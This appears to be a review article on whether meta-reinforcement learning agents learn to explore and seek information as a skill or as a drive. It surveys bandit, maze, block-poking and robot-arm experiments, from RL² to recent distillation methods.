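# Learned exploration and information-seeking in meta-reinforcement learning agents

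## How agents learn to explore, and what a drive would add

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Such agents often start to investigate their surroundings. They try an unfamiliar lever, push a block to find out how heavy it is, or give up points to see a clue. They learn to do this without being programmed or directly rewarded for it, because agents that find things out early tend to score better later. This behaviour may come from curiosity, meaning a drive to seek information, or it might equally be a skill that improved scores during training. The difference should show when information is useless, since an agent with a drive should still seek it.

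### Rewards, policies and the cost of finding out

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The state is the picture of the track plus the car's speed, the actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and the reward is 1 at the finish line and 0 everywhere else. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into its next action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

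What training tries to increase is the return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{t}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and as almost nothing when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Unlike most machine learning systems, an RL agent has to gather its own data. It must therefore balance exploration, which is choosing an action for what it will reveal, against exploitation, which is choosing the action that looks best given what it already knows. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) describes how an agent that visits only a small part of its environment will decide badly because it knows too little, while one that keeps going to unfamiliar places gives up reward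 it could have had now.

### Random actions and exploration bonuses

The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then. Under ε-greedy, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε, and a random action with probability ε. This rule needs no record of past visits, has only one setting to tune, and works well in many problems. It does badly when the reward comes only after a long sequence of correct moves. With four possible moves at each step, the chance of completing a particular sequence of twenty at random is about one in a trillion. The usual test case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb, jump and fetch a key before scoring any points. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reports that ε-greedy performed poorly on this game, while agents with an exploration bonus consistently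 reached 2,500 points.

An exploration bonus is extra reward that designers add for novelty or surprise. Amin and colleagues trace the idea to the 1970s and describe a version that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, in which the agent earned reward wherever its model of the world predicted badly, and "boredom" set in as the predictions improved. Some modern bonuses shrink as the agent sees the same thing again, while others reward prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with only prediction error as reward. One version outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, partly because losing a life sends the agent back to an opening screen that it can already predict perfectly, so an agent rewarded for surprise learns to stay alive. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda,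 Edwards and colleagues (2018) combined a related bonus with the game's own reward and beat average human play on Montezuma's Revenge, without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

Novelty and surprise are only stand-ins for useful information. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues placed a television in a 3D maze and let the agent control it. The agent could produce unpredictable pictures at will and collect its bonus without making progress through the maze.

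In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved that this worry can come true. They imagined a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark, and playing with the display, which keeps producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. An agent that maximises surprise always picks the display, and so does one that maximises a count bonus if it has at least 64 steps in which to collect it. By contrast, a bonus for the total information gained about which world is real does favour the better explorer, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each of them some probability.

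Bonuses are still used for language models. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one given when a model consults a textbook and then solves the problem correctly. The bonus shrinks over training but never reaches zero. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), though, exploration in this kind of training still comes mainly from randomness in how the model chooses each next word or word fragment. A bonus may also add little. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a search agent rewarded only for exactly right answers with an otherwise identical agent that received up to 0.1 more for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had found. The range of problems the agent could solve grew more without the bonus. The comparison is somewhat uneven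 because a memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the training of the agent with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000.

An agent trained with a novelty bonus seeks novelty because the designer rewards it for doing so. Learned exploration is exploration that emerges without such a bonus.

### Training over many tasks

Standard RL trains an agent for one task, such as driving on a dry track. If heavy rain makes the track slippery, the agent may have to train again from scratch, although most of what it knows about driving still applies. Meta-RL trains the agent on tracks that vary in slipperiness, so it has to find out quickly how slippery each track is and drive accordingly.

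*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes meta-reinforcement learning as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent makes a series of attempts, or episodes, at one task and adapts as it goes; the whole series is called a trial. The outer loop trains the agent by drawing a task, running the inner loop on it, adjusting the weights according to the rewards, and repeating with another task.

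In RL², a popular design, the inner loop learns by updating the network's memory rather than its weights. The network is recurrent, so it carries an internal memory from each step to the next, and its inputs include its last action and reward. The memory persists across the episodes of a trial and resets only when a new task begins. By the third episode it can hold what happened in the first two, so the network's behaviour changes as its memory fills up, even though its weights stay fixed. The outer loop slowly trains the weights that make this fast learning possible.

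RL² training maximises this objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $M$ is a task from the distribution $p(M)$, and the sum runs over a trial of $H$ episodes with $T$ steps each. The formula gives the expected total reward over a whole trial, averaged over tasks, and has no term for information.

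The objective favours exploration when that sum covers enough steps. Suppose every task offers two machines. One always gives 5 points. The other gives 10 every time in a quarter of the tasks and nothing in the rest, and the agent can only find out which by trying it. If a trial allows one pull, the reliable machine is better, because it gives 5 points and the other averages 2.5. If a trial allows ten pulls, the reliable machine earns 50, ignoring discounting. An agent that tries the uncertain machine first, and then keeps to whichever is better, averages 2.5 from the first pull and 6.25 from each of the other nine, for a total of 58.75. That first pull earns nothing in three tasks out of four, but training can still reinforce it because the sum used to credit that pull includes the rewards that follow. The two strategies earn the same on average over three pulls, and the advantage of testing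 first grows as trials get longer.

In Beck and colleagues' running example, a robot chef enters an unfamiliar kitchen and opens every cabinet. The robot earns reward for cooking a meal, not for opening cabinets, but it cooks sooner if it knows where the pans are. Designers can also leave the first few episodes out of the total reward that the agent is trained to maximize. Exploring during those episodes then doesn't lower the total, so the agent can take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

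### What information is worth

The chef should not go on opening cabinets for ever, and decision theory offers a way to calculate when to stop. The value of information is the gain in expected reward from choosing after an observation and not before it:

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[R\mid a,o]\right]-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]$$

In the first term, the agent sees an observation $o$ and then picks the action $a$ with the highest expected reward $R$. In the second, it picks without seeing $o$. The difference is never negative, since the agent can always ignore what it saw, and the observation is worth making when the difference exceeds the reward the agent gives up to make it.

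An agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides 10 points, and it can look behind them first for a 1-point penalty. If the doors are equally likely to hide the points, guessing yields 5 points on average, while looking first guarantees 9. If earlier evidence has made one door 95% likely, opening it without looking yields 9.5 points on average, so the agent should not look. Looking is the better choice only when the likelier door has less than a 90% chance of hiding the points.

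In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) built RL agents around this measure. They point out that knowledge is valuable only when it changes what the agent does. If the agent is 95% sure of its choice, a look changes that choice one time in twenty and gains 10 points when it does, so a look is worth half a point on average.

The same effect is stronger when the look is unreliable. If it names the right door only 80% of the time, it is still worth 3 points at even odds. At 95 to 5 it is worth nothing, even if no points are deducted for looking. If it points to the unlikely door, the probability of that door rises from 5% to about 17%, so the agent should still open the other one. The agent has learned something about the doors, but the information is useless because it cannot change which action is best.

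A perfect reward-maximiser therefore stops looking without needing a stopping rule, because the value of another look falls towards zero as the agent becomes confident, while the reward it loses by looking stays the same. However, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that calculating this value one step at a time can give a very limited view of what an action might reveal. For example, if a lock needs a two-part code, the first half alone won't open it, so an agent that values each half separately will look for neither.

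The Bayes-adaptive formulation avoids this by treating the agent's beliefs as part of the state. In the door problem, the state is "in front of two doors, with a 50% belief in the left one". Looking leaves the agent in the same place but changes its state, because it is now certain and expects 10 points instead of 5. Bayes' rule determines how each observation shifts the belief. Since information can lead to better states, planning for reward includes planning what to find out, and exploration becomes part of optimal behaviour. *VariBAD* (2019), which introduced a meta-RL method along these lines, stresses that the optimal policy explores only as far as this helps its expected return in the time available.

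Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) illustrate this in *BAMDP Shaping* with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where a meal is worth 21 points. A nearby bush has a one-in-ten chance of having better food, and crawling over to check loses 5 points. The optimal caterpillar checks the bush if the discount factor is high enough, because future meals then count for more. Otherwise it stays and eats the weed, and never learns what is in the bush.

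Beck and colleagues show that the Bayes-adaptive objective is the meta-RL objective for a trial with no free episodes. Exact solutions are feasible only for the simplest problems, but a network that remembers its history has all the information needed to compute the agent's beliefs. In principle, then, training on reward alone can produce a nearly ideal explorer, one that gathers information only when doing so increases expected reward.

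### A learned tendency or a drive

In practice, a network may learn a cruder rule, such as "look first, then choose." If looking nearly always increased reward in training, this rule will score almost as well as the full calculation. It may be impossible to tell from behavior on the training tasks whether the network has learned this rule, the ideal policy, or a real drive to seek information.

A drive is a disposition to seek something across different goals, even when doing so does not serve the task at hand. Amin and colleagues summarise a related distinction from psychology between intrinsic motivation, where a person finds satisfaction in the activity itself, and extrinsic motivation, where a person does it for a separate outcome. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats an RL agent's motivation to seek information as extrinsic, with information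 a means to reward and not an end. An agent with an exploration bonus is arguably an exception, since its designers have made novelty an end. For agents without such a bonus, experiments are needed to show whether training has made information an end, and four questions help to sort the evidence.

1. Does the behaviour carry over to new goals? An agent that opens boxes because boxes held the reward in training may have a habit about boxes and nothing more. If it also investigates when the goal is one it never trained on, the tendency is broader than that. It could still be a skill, since good skills transfer too.

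2. Does it stop when the uncertainty is resolved? At the doors, a reward-maximiser stops as soon as another look costs more than it can gain. An agent that carries on is either misjudging the value of the look or has some preference for looking that the task reward does not explain.

3. Does it appear with no task? If there is nothing to achieve, information has nothing to improve. But an agent that has always received a task sooner or later has good reason to look around beforehand, as the chef does when it opens the cabinets before anyone has ordered dinner. Exploration without a task is suggestive at best.

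4. Will the agent pay for useless information? This is the hardest test to explain away, because every point the agent spends is a loss by the standard of its own training. Even if most goals give an agent some reason to seek information, that reason lapses when the information cannot change what it should do. The experimenter still has to show that the agent could tell the information was useless, for instance by checking that it ignores the same observation when choosing its next action.

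## Recurrent agents that pay for information in bandits and mazes

Two groups published nearly the same method in November 2016. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave the design its name, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) came from parallel work at DeepMind. Both networks received their last action and reward as inputs, and the *RL²* network also received a flag marking the end of each episode.

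The reward input is essential. When Wang and colleagues removed it, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance.

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. The agent has a limited number of pulls and tries to earn as much as it can.

### Eleven arms and five pulls

Pulling an arm normally gives both a reward and information, so an observer can't easily tell which of them explains the choice. Wang and colleagues separated the two with an eleven-armed bandit whose rewards are fixed within each trial. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the good one. Each trial lasts five pulls, and the good arm changes at random between trials.

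On the first pull, an ordinary arm pays 1.4 on average and the eleventh pays 0.55. Choosing the eleventh therefore sacrifices 0.85 points. Without it, the best an agent can do is try the ordinary arms one by one and stay with the good one if it turns up. The chance of having found it grows by a tenth with each pull, so the average payout grows by 0.4:

$$1.4+1.8+2.2+2.6+3.0=11.0$$

An agent that starts with the eleventh arm can collect 5 points on each of the other four pulls:

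$$0.55+4\times 5=20.55$$

Pulling the eleventh arm for its information nearly doubles the return. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used in training, the totals shrink to about 6.8 without the information and 12.4 with it. Pulling that arm would be a mistake only if the trial ended after a single pull.

The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the good arm for the rest of the trial, which is the optimal strategy. Two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, did worse. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. It never pulls the eleventh arm for its information, because under every hypothesis some ordinary arm gives a reward of 5 and is a better choice. UCB, which favours the arms it has tried least, kept moving to untried arms even after finding the good one.

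Training did not reward gathering information in itself. Wang and colleagues used an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the choice of action, but it favours no particular arm and they reduced it to zero over the course of training. The network gave up immediate reward for information because doing so had led to more reward later.

It's less clear that the network weighed the value of the information. The eleventh arm was informative in every trial, and the information was always worth the reward given up to get it. A fixed routine of pulling arm 11, and then the arm that matches its payout, would do just as well. The network stopped after pulling arm 11 once, but a second pull would have lost 4.45 points on average, so training could have taught it to stop there. No trial offered useless information, which would have been the best test of whether the network sought information only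 when it was useful or sought it regardless.

### Ordinary bandits

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with several hand-designed algorithms on bandits whose arms give 1 point with a fixed but unknown probability and nothing otherwise. The Gittins index scores each arm separately, and picking the arm with the highest score is optimal when pulls are unlimited and later rewards count for less. A greedy agent picks the arm with the best average reward so far. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits for some of the settings they tried.

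| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

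RL² could slightly outperform the Gittins index because these trials had a fixed end and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index. With ten pulls, the greedy agent does almost as well as any other method, so a good score there is little evidence of exploration. The longer trials are a better test. With 100 pulls and 50 arms, RL² earned about 7 points more than the greedy agent.

The largest shortfall came with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. So the network could carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

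Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test with two arms and 100 pulls. Their networks beat Thompson sampling and UCB but did worse than the Gittins index. These results average the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they don't show how a typical run performs.

Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on small random worlds with ten states and five actions, where an action affects what the agent can do next. Over ten episodes, RL² earned 156.2 points, while one of its rivals, an algorithm that added an exploration bonus for rarely visited states and actions, earned 150.2. Over 100 episodes, the rival did better, with 1,935.1 points to 1,913.7 for RL². They think RL² did well in short trials because it started exploiting sooner. Ten episodes are too few to learn such a world properly, so exploring it thoroughly brings little benefit.

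### Mazes

For a harder test, Duan and colleagues put the agent in a 3D maze that it saw only through a simulated camera. It earned 1 point for reaching a target and lost 0.04 points for every step and a small amount for bumping into walls. Each trial gave it two attempts at the same maze with the target in the same place. An ideal agent would search efficiently on the first attempt and go straight to the target on the second.

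On small mazes that the agent had never seen, successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and second attempts 39.1. On mazes larger than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. The second attempt was no longer than the first in 91.7% of small mazes and 71.4% of large ones. When the agent got five attempts, its paths became slightly longer after the second but stayed shorter than on the first.

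Wang and colleagues describe a similar result from a navigation experiment by Piotr Mirowski and others. The goal moved between four alcoves of a fixed maze. An agent with memory needed about 100 steps to find it the first time and about 30 on later visits, while an agent without memory did not improve.

These results are good evidence that the agents remember and use what they find. They are weaker evidence that the agents give up reward to get information, because an agent has to search for the target anyway to score on its first attempt, and it learns the location for later attempts in the process.

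Duan and colleagues observed that the agent sometimes lost track of the target and kept searching during the second attempt. Results also varied greatly with the network's random starting weights, and the maze figures above come from the best run. Wang and colleagues had the same problem in a task with two unfamiliar pictures, where choosing one earned a point and choosing the other lost a point. A successful agent learned from its first choice and picked correctly from then on. Even with the best settings, only 43% of networks reached top performance, and 26% did with a simpler design.

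### How close the agents come to optimal

An agent can benefit from exploring and still explore too much. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) measured how far trained networks are from the best possible agent, the ideal explorer of the Bayes-adaptive formulation, which knows the full distribution of tasks. When there are two arms that each give a reward or nothing, this agent needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm.

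The comparison covered ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the flips of a biased coin, and four two-armed bandits. All were simple enough that the optimal answer could be computed. On the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues compared total rewards over 500 test trials for each of ten trained networks. The networks were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agent. Their behaviour differed early in training, then converged to the same near-optimal solution.

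Internal states were harder to compare because the network's memory held 512 numbers. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. They then let the receiving agent choose actions using the translated memory and checked whether those actions earned as much reward.

Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked very well, so the network's memory held the information that the optimal agent uses. The reverse translation was less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network keeps distinctions that don't matter. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the optimal agent in the same state, since only the counts matter, but they may leave the network in different states. Similarity between the memories is weak evidence by itself, because even untrained networks scored well on this measure in the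 bandit tasks. A random recurrent network tends to keep a trace of everything that has happened, from which a good enough translator can recover the counts.

The networks match the reward of the optimal agent, which values information only as a means to reward, so they can't be giving up much reward to gain information for its own sake. However, comparing rewards can only reveal departures from optimal behavior that lower reward, so it can't show whether a network prefers the more informative of two equally good actions.

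The match also requires that the network can represent the optimal solution and that training fully converges. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates both conditions for prediction tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that the evidence for optimality comes from tasks built to have a computable answer. On simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, RL² improves a little at first and then hardly learns.

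### Buying information without using it

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a wider set of tasks. They confirmed that RL² earns near-optimal reward on two-armed bandits and that its memory is less compact than the optimal agent's.

Kuo and colleagues also reused the eleven-armed bandit, now with six pulls, and made the clue harder to read by supplying the payout as a plain number. Wang and colleagues had given each possible payout its own input to the network, so 0.3 and 0.4 arrived as separate signals. RL² still learned to pull the informative arm first, but then failed to use the information consistently.

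Training can sustain this odd behaviour because buying the clue can increase reward even if the agent doesn't always use it. Over six pulls, searching through the ordinary arms earns 14.4 points on average. An agent that buys the clue earns more than that if it chooses the good arm on just 45% of its remaining pulls. The agent can therefore learn to buy the clue routinely before it learns to use it reliably.

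Kuo and colleagues then trained a version whose memory also had to predict the next observation and reward, and this version learned the optimal strategy. The policy still trained on task reward, with no bonus for information, so RL² had lacked a usable memory of the clue.

In another of their tasks, the agent chooses between two doors, gaining 10 points if it finds a treasure and losing 100 if it finds a tiger. It can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is wrong 20% or 30% of the time. RL² came close to the optimal return. This is better evidence of a flexible policy than the eleven-armed bandit provides, because the right number of listens depends on what the agent has heard. RL² fell short in the hardest version, where the tiger could change doors and the sounds were wrong 30% of the time.

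### When the task changes

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied when exploration stops being worthwhile. In their bandit, one arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives a noisy reward whose mean varies between trials and averages −1 across them, so trying it usually loses points. Testing this arm is worthwhile only if its mean varies widely between trials, the noise is modest, and enough pulls remain to benefit from a good result.

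They calculated how much testing is optimal under many combinations of these conditions, and trained RL² networks on the same combinations. The networks closely matched the calculation, testing when it was optimal and otherwise taking the safe arm from the start. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) found that memory matters too, since exploration fails to emerge when the agent can look back over too few steps.

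We would expect this if exploration is a skill that networks learn when it increases their reward. But each network trained under a single set of conditions, so the result doesn't show that one network can turn exploration on and off as its value changes. Whether a network learned to explore also depended partly on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights under conditions where testing the uncertain arm was only slightly better than playing safe. Some learned to explore, and others never tried that arm.

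One experiment used a small grid maze with trials of different lengths. A low reward was always in the same place, while higher rewards moved around. Agents trained on short trials went straight to the low reward, and those trained on longer trials searched for something better. Neither group adapted well to a new trial length, and reward per step fell as the length got further from the one used in training. This doesn't prove that the agents had learned a fixed habit, because an ideal agent would also misjudge how much to explore if it was wrong about the time left.

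The earlier bandit experiments show similar limits. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of arms whose chances of reward always added up to 100%, so pulling either arm gave information about both. These agents coped with new pairs of the same kind, including pairs that were harder to tell apart than those in training. When the arms were independent, they did worse than agents trained on independent arms. Kuo and colleagues trained RL² on the moving tiger with sounds that were right 70% of the time, then raised this to 80%. RL² could not take full advantage of the more reliable sounds. It scored −25.6, while the version with the predictive memory scored −15.9, close to optimal.

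## Agents that poke blocks to find hidden mass and structure

Most of the bandit trials ended after a fixed number of pulls, so the agents never had to decide whether they knew enough. Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left that decision to the agent. Their agents examine simulated blocks that look alike but differ in mass, or in which of them are stuck together. These differences aren't visible, so the agent has to push the blocks and see what happens.

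### Poke or answer

Each episode has three phases. The agent interacts with the blocks, gives an answer, and receives a positive reward if the answer is right or a negative one if it is wrong. At every step the agent can either poke something or answer, so it decides when to stop interacting. The episode ends when the agent answers or runs out of time, and running out of time also brings a negative reward.

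Much as in RL², a recurrent network has to work out the blocks' hidden properties from its memory of its pokes, but it gets only one attempt at each set.

A poke doesn't lose the agent any points directly, but it delays the answer, and discounting reduces the value of a later reward. Suppose a right answer gives 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and the agent is 90% sure. Answering now earns 0.8 points on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, another poke is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer above about 92.1%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 90.4%. Denil and colleagues used both values, so they could vary the penalty for gathering information without changing the task.

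Discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so under this reward scheme an agent with less than an even chance of being right gains by delaying its answer, even if it learns nothing in the meantime. A few early pokes are therefore weak evidence of information-seeking. Which pokes the agent chooses and when it stops are better evidence.

### The heaviest of four blocks

In the first task, four blocks of equal size stand in a row and can move only up and down. Four of the agent's eight actions push one of the blocks with a fixed force, and the other four name a block as the heaviest. Heavier blocks move less when pushed. Some agents received the height of each block as numbers, and others worked from images.

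A parameter called β sets the difficulty. The simulator picks one block at random and draws its mass from Beta(β, 1), a distribution that favours high values between 0 and 1. It draws the other three masses from Beta(1, β), which favours low values. A larger β tends to make the difference in mass between the chosen block and the others larger. The last column of the table gives the chance, implied by these distributions, that one of the three blocks drawn from Beta(1, β) is the heaviest.

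| β | Average mass of the "heavy" block | Average mass of a "light" block | Chance that a "light" block is the heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | about 1 in 90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | about 1 in 8 |

An agent that finds a heavy block can safely answer at once when β = 10, but when β = 3 that block may be only the second heaviest.

Denil and colleagues trained three agents at each difficulty, with a discount factor of 0.95. The agents on the easy setting answered as soon as they found a heavy block, which takes about two pokes on average. The agents on the hard setting seldom answered before their fourth poke, the earliest they could have tried every block.

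The easy setting is close to a test of whether agents seek useless information. Once an agent has found one very heavy block, the masses of the blocks it hasn't touched are still unknown, but they almost certainly can't change the answer. The agents mostly left those blocks alone. An agent with a strong drive to find things out would have poked them anyway, but a weak drive could have gone unnoticed because each extra poke reduced the value of a right answer by 5%.

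Each of these agents trained at a single difficulty, so each may have learned a routine suited to that difficulty. Lange and Sprekeler's bandit networks had the same limitation. Differences in one agent's behavior between episodes are better evidence, and Denil and colleagues looked for them in agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99. They ran each agent for 100,000 steps and compared each episode's length with the gap in mass between the two heaviest blocks. The agents tended to take longer when the gap was small, and this correlation was clear even though episode lengths varied a lot.

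A fixed routine can't produce this pattern, because the agent knows nothing about the gap until it starts poking. Its decision to stop must depend on what it has observed. But it need not calculate the value of another poke, since a rule such as "carry on until one block clearly moves less than the rest" would have much the same effect. A small gap also often means that no block is very heavy, so an agent looking only for a very heavy block would take longer too.

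No agent reached perfect accuracy on this task, and accuracy levelled off lower on the harder settings. Denil and colleagues attribute this to episodes in which the two heaviest blocks have almost the same mass.

### Counting the pieces of a tower

The second task starts with a tower of five blocks that always looks the same. In each episode the simulator invisibly joins some of the blocks, and the agent has to say how many separate pieces the tower contains. All five answers are equally common, so an agent that always gave the same one would be right a fifth of the time.

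Some agents could push any block directly in one of four directions. Others controlled a large ball, the "fist", and had to knock the tower over with it. Both kinds solved the task almost perfectly. The agents with the fist learned faster, even though they could move the blocks only indirectly, possibly because one blow can shift several blocks at once.

An agent could do well here without paying much attention to the evidence, by hitting the tower, waiting a set number of steps and then counting the pieces. To check for this, Denil and colleagues trained an agent with the fist to act every 0.1 seconds of simulated time, and then tested it with shorter intervals, down to 0.01 seconds. At 0.01 seconds, the fist needs ten times as many actions to cover the same distance, and the tower takes ten times as many to fall.

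When each action covered less simulated time, the agent took about ten times as many actions, so its episodes lasted nearly as long in simulated time as before, and its accuracy fell only slightly. An agent that counted steps would have answered much too early, so this one was waiting for something it could see. The test involved only one agent and doesn't show what that was. The agent may have answered once the number of pieces was clear, or it may have waited for the blocks to stop moving whether or not the answer was already obvious.

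### Swapping the pokes for random ones

Denil and colleagues also tested whether the agent's choice of pokes matters. They let trained agents decide when to answer and what answer to give, but replaced every poke with a random one.

In the heaviest-block task, replacing the learned pokes with random ones had little effect on episode length but lowered accuracy at all three difficulties, for agents that worked from numbers and for those that worked from images. In the tower task, agents with random pokes generally took longer to answer and were much less accurate. The learned pokes therefore produced more useful evidence, at least for these agents.

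The comparison probably overstates the difference between learned and random poking. The networks had only learned to interpret the results of their own pokes, and random poking produced sequences of events that were rare in their training. A fairer baseline would have been a network trained from the start to answer after random pokes.

### What the block tasks leave out

The reward depended on the hidden property in every episode, and no agent ever met blocks whose masses it already knew, so the agents had no reason to learn when poking is useless from the start. Apart from the change in time steps, the test episodes were of the same kind as the training episodes.

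The published learning curves show only the best five of ten runs with different random seeds, so they indicate how well the method can work but give little evidence of how reliably it does.

Denil and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour carries over to new goals. They acknowledge this gap, asking how to get an agent that can judge mass to use that ability in a new task, and whether an agent that judges mass by hitting things could learn to use a scale. An agent that had learned only to poke these blocks and name the heaviest would produce every result in the paper.

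### Robots that get one attempt

A robot usually has to do something harder with what it finds out than name a block, which takes a single action. In *Poke and Strike*, Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to strike a puck into a goal beyond the arm's reach. The right stroke depends on the puck's friction and centre of mass, and the robot can't retrieve the puck after a wrong stroke.

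Aoyama and colleagues' baselines included two policies that could use past observations and were trained only on the task reward. Both learned to push the puck before striking it, although pushing earned no reward. The pushes didn't help much. These policies succeeded in 35.4% and 23.3% of attempts, compared with 25.4% for a policy that couldn't use past observations. The researchers attribute this to the reward arriving only after the strike, which makes it hard to learn the value of the earlier push.

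The paper's own method reached 90.1% by using two policies. One explores, and is rewarded when a separate network can estimate the puck's properties accurately enough. The other has already learned to strike a puck with given properties. The researchers set the required accuracy by feeding the striking policy wrong values for one property at a time and measuring how fast its success rate fell. Errors in sliding friction lowered the success rate much more than errors in static friction, so the exploring policy must estimate sliding friction more precisely.

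These task-specific tolerances mattered. When Aoyama and colleagues applied the loosest tolerance to every property, task success dropped to 47.3%. When they applied the strictest, the exploring policy met it only 8.0% of the time. The designers also set the threshold for estimated uncertainty below which the robot stops exploring and strikes. On a real arm, with three pucks of different friction, this worked in eight of nine attempts.

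The evidence of learned exploration comes from the baselines, not the 90.1% result, because the designers rewarded probing directly to get that result. The baselines suggest that task reward alone can lead an agent to test objects long before it becomes good at using the results, as happened with RL² and the numerical clue.

Other projects also build exploration into the training. *Environment Probing Interaction Policies* (2019) describes a separate probing policy that earns reward when its actions make the environment easier to predict. With a curiosity reward and no task, the agents in *Causal Curiosity* (2020) learned to grasp and lift blocks to tell heavy ones from light ones. In *Learning to infer and manipulate through distributed whole-arm interaction* (2026), Zhang, Shahabi and colleagues built a soft robot arm that finds and wraps objects without cameras. A pretrained exploration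 policy guided the arm's training, and it succeeded in 71.1% of real attempts. The simulated humanoid in *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to Denil and colleagues' agents because it learned to search for objects through reinforcement learning from scratch, although it searches by looking rather than touching.

### Copying an expert that never has to search

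Agents may not need reward to learn to probe. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a student policy to imitate an expert that can see everything, including the hidden property. The expert seems an unlikely teacher of exploration because it never explores.

Poddar and colleagues explain the method with three doors, one of which is correct. The student tries a door and remembers the result. The expert then walks straight to the correct door, and the student trains to predict this move from its own history. If the student's door was wrong, the expert goes to each of the other two equally often, so the student learns to try one of those. After two failures, the expert always goes to the remaining door. Although the expert never demonstrates a search, the student learns to search without returning to doors it has ruled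 out.

In simulated robot tasks, this method needed about 100 times fewer training steps than the RL methods it was compared with. Poddar and colleagues then switched off the cameras of a real robot arm and had it pick up a cube. The arm tried one spot after another, using the position of its gripper to tell whether it had caught anything. Over ten trials, it succeeded 40% more often than a policy that had copied the expert.

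The resulting student behaves much like Thompson sampling. It tries only actions that would be right in some possible world, the same weakness that kept Thompson sampling from pulling the informative eleventh arm. In the heaviest-block task, an expert that knew the masses would name the heaviest block immediately, so a student imitating it could never learn to poke. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the student can't reduce its uncertainty when getting the information requires actions the expert doesn't take. Denil and colleagues' agents needed the reward to learn actions that serve only as tests.

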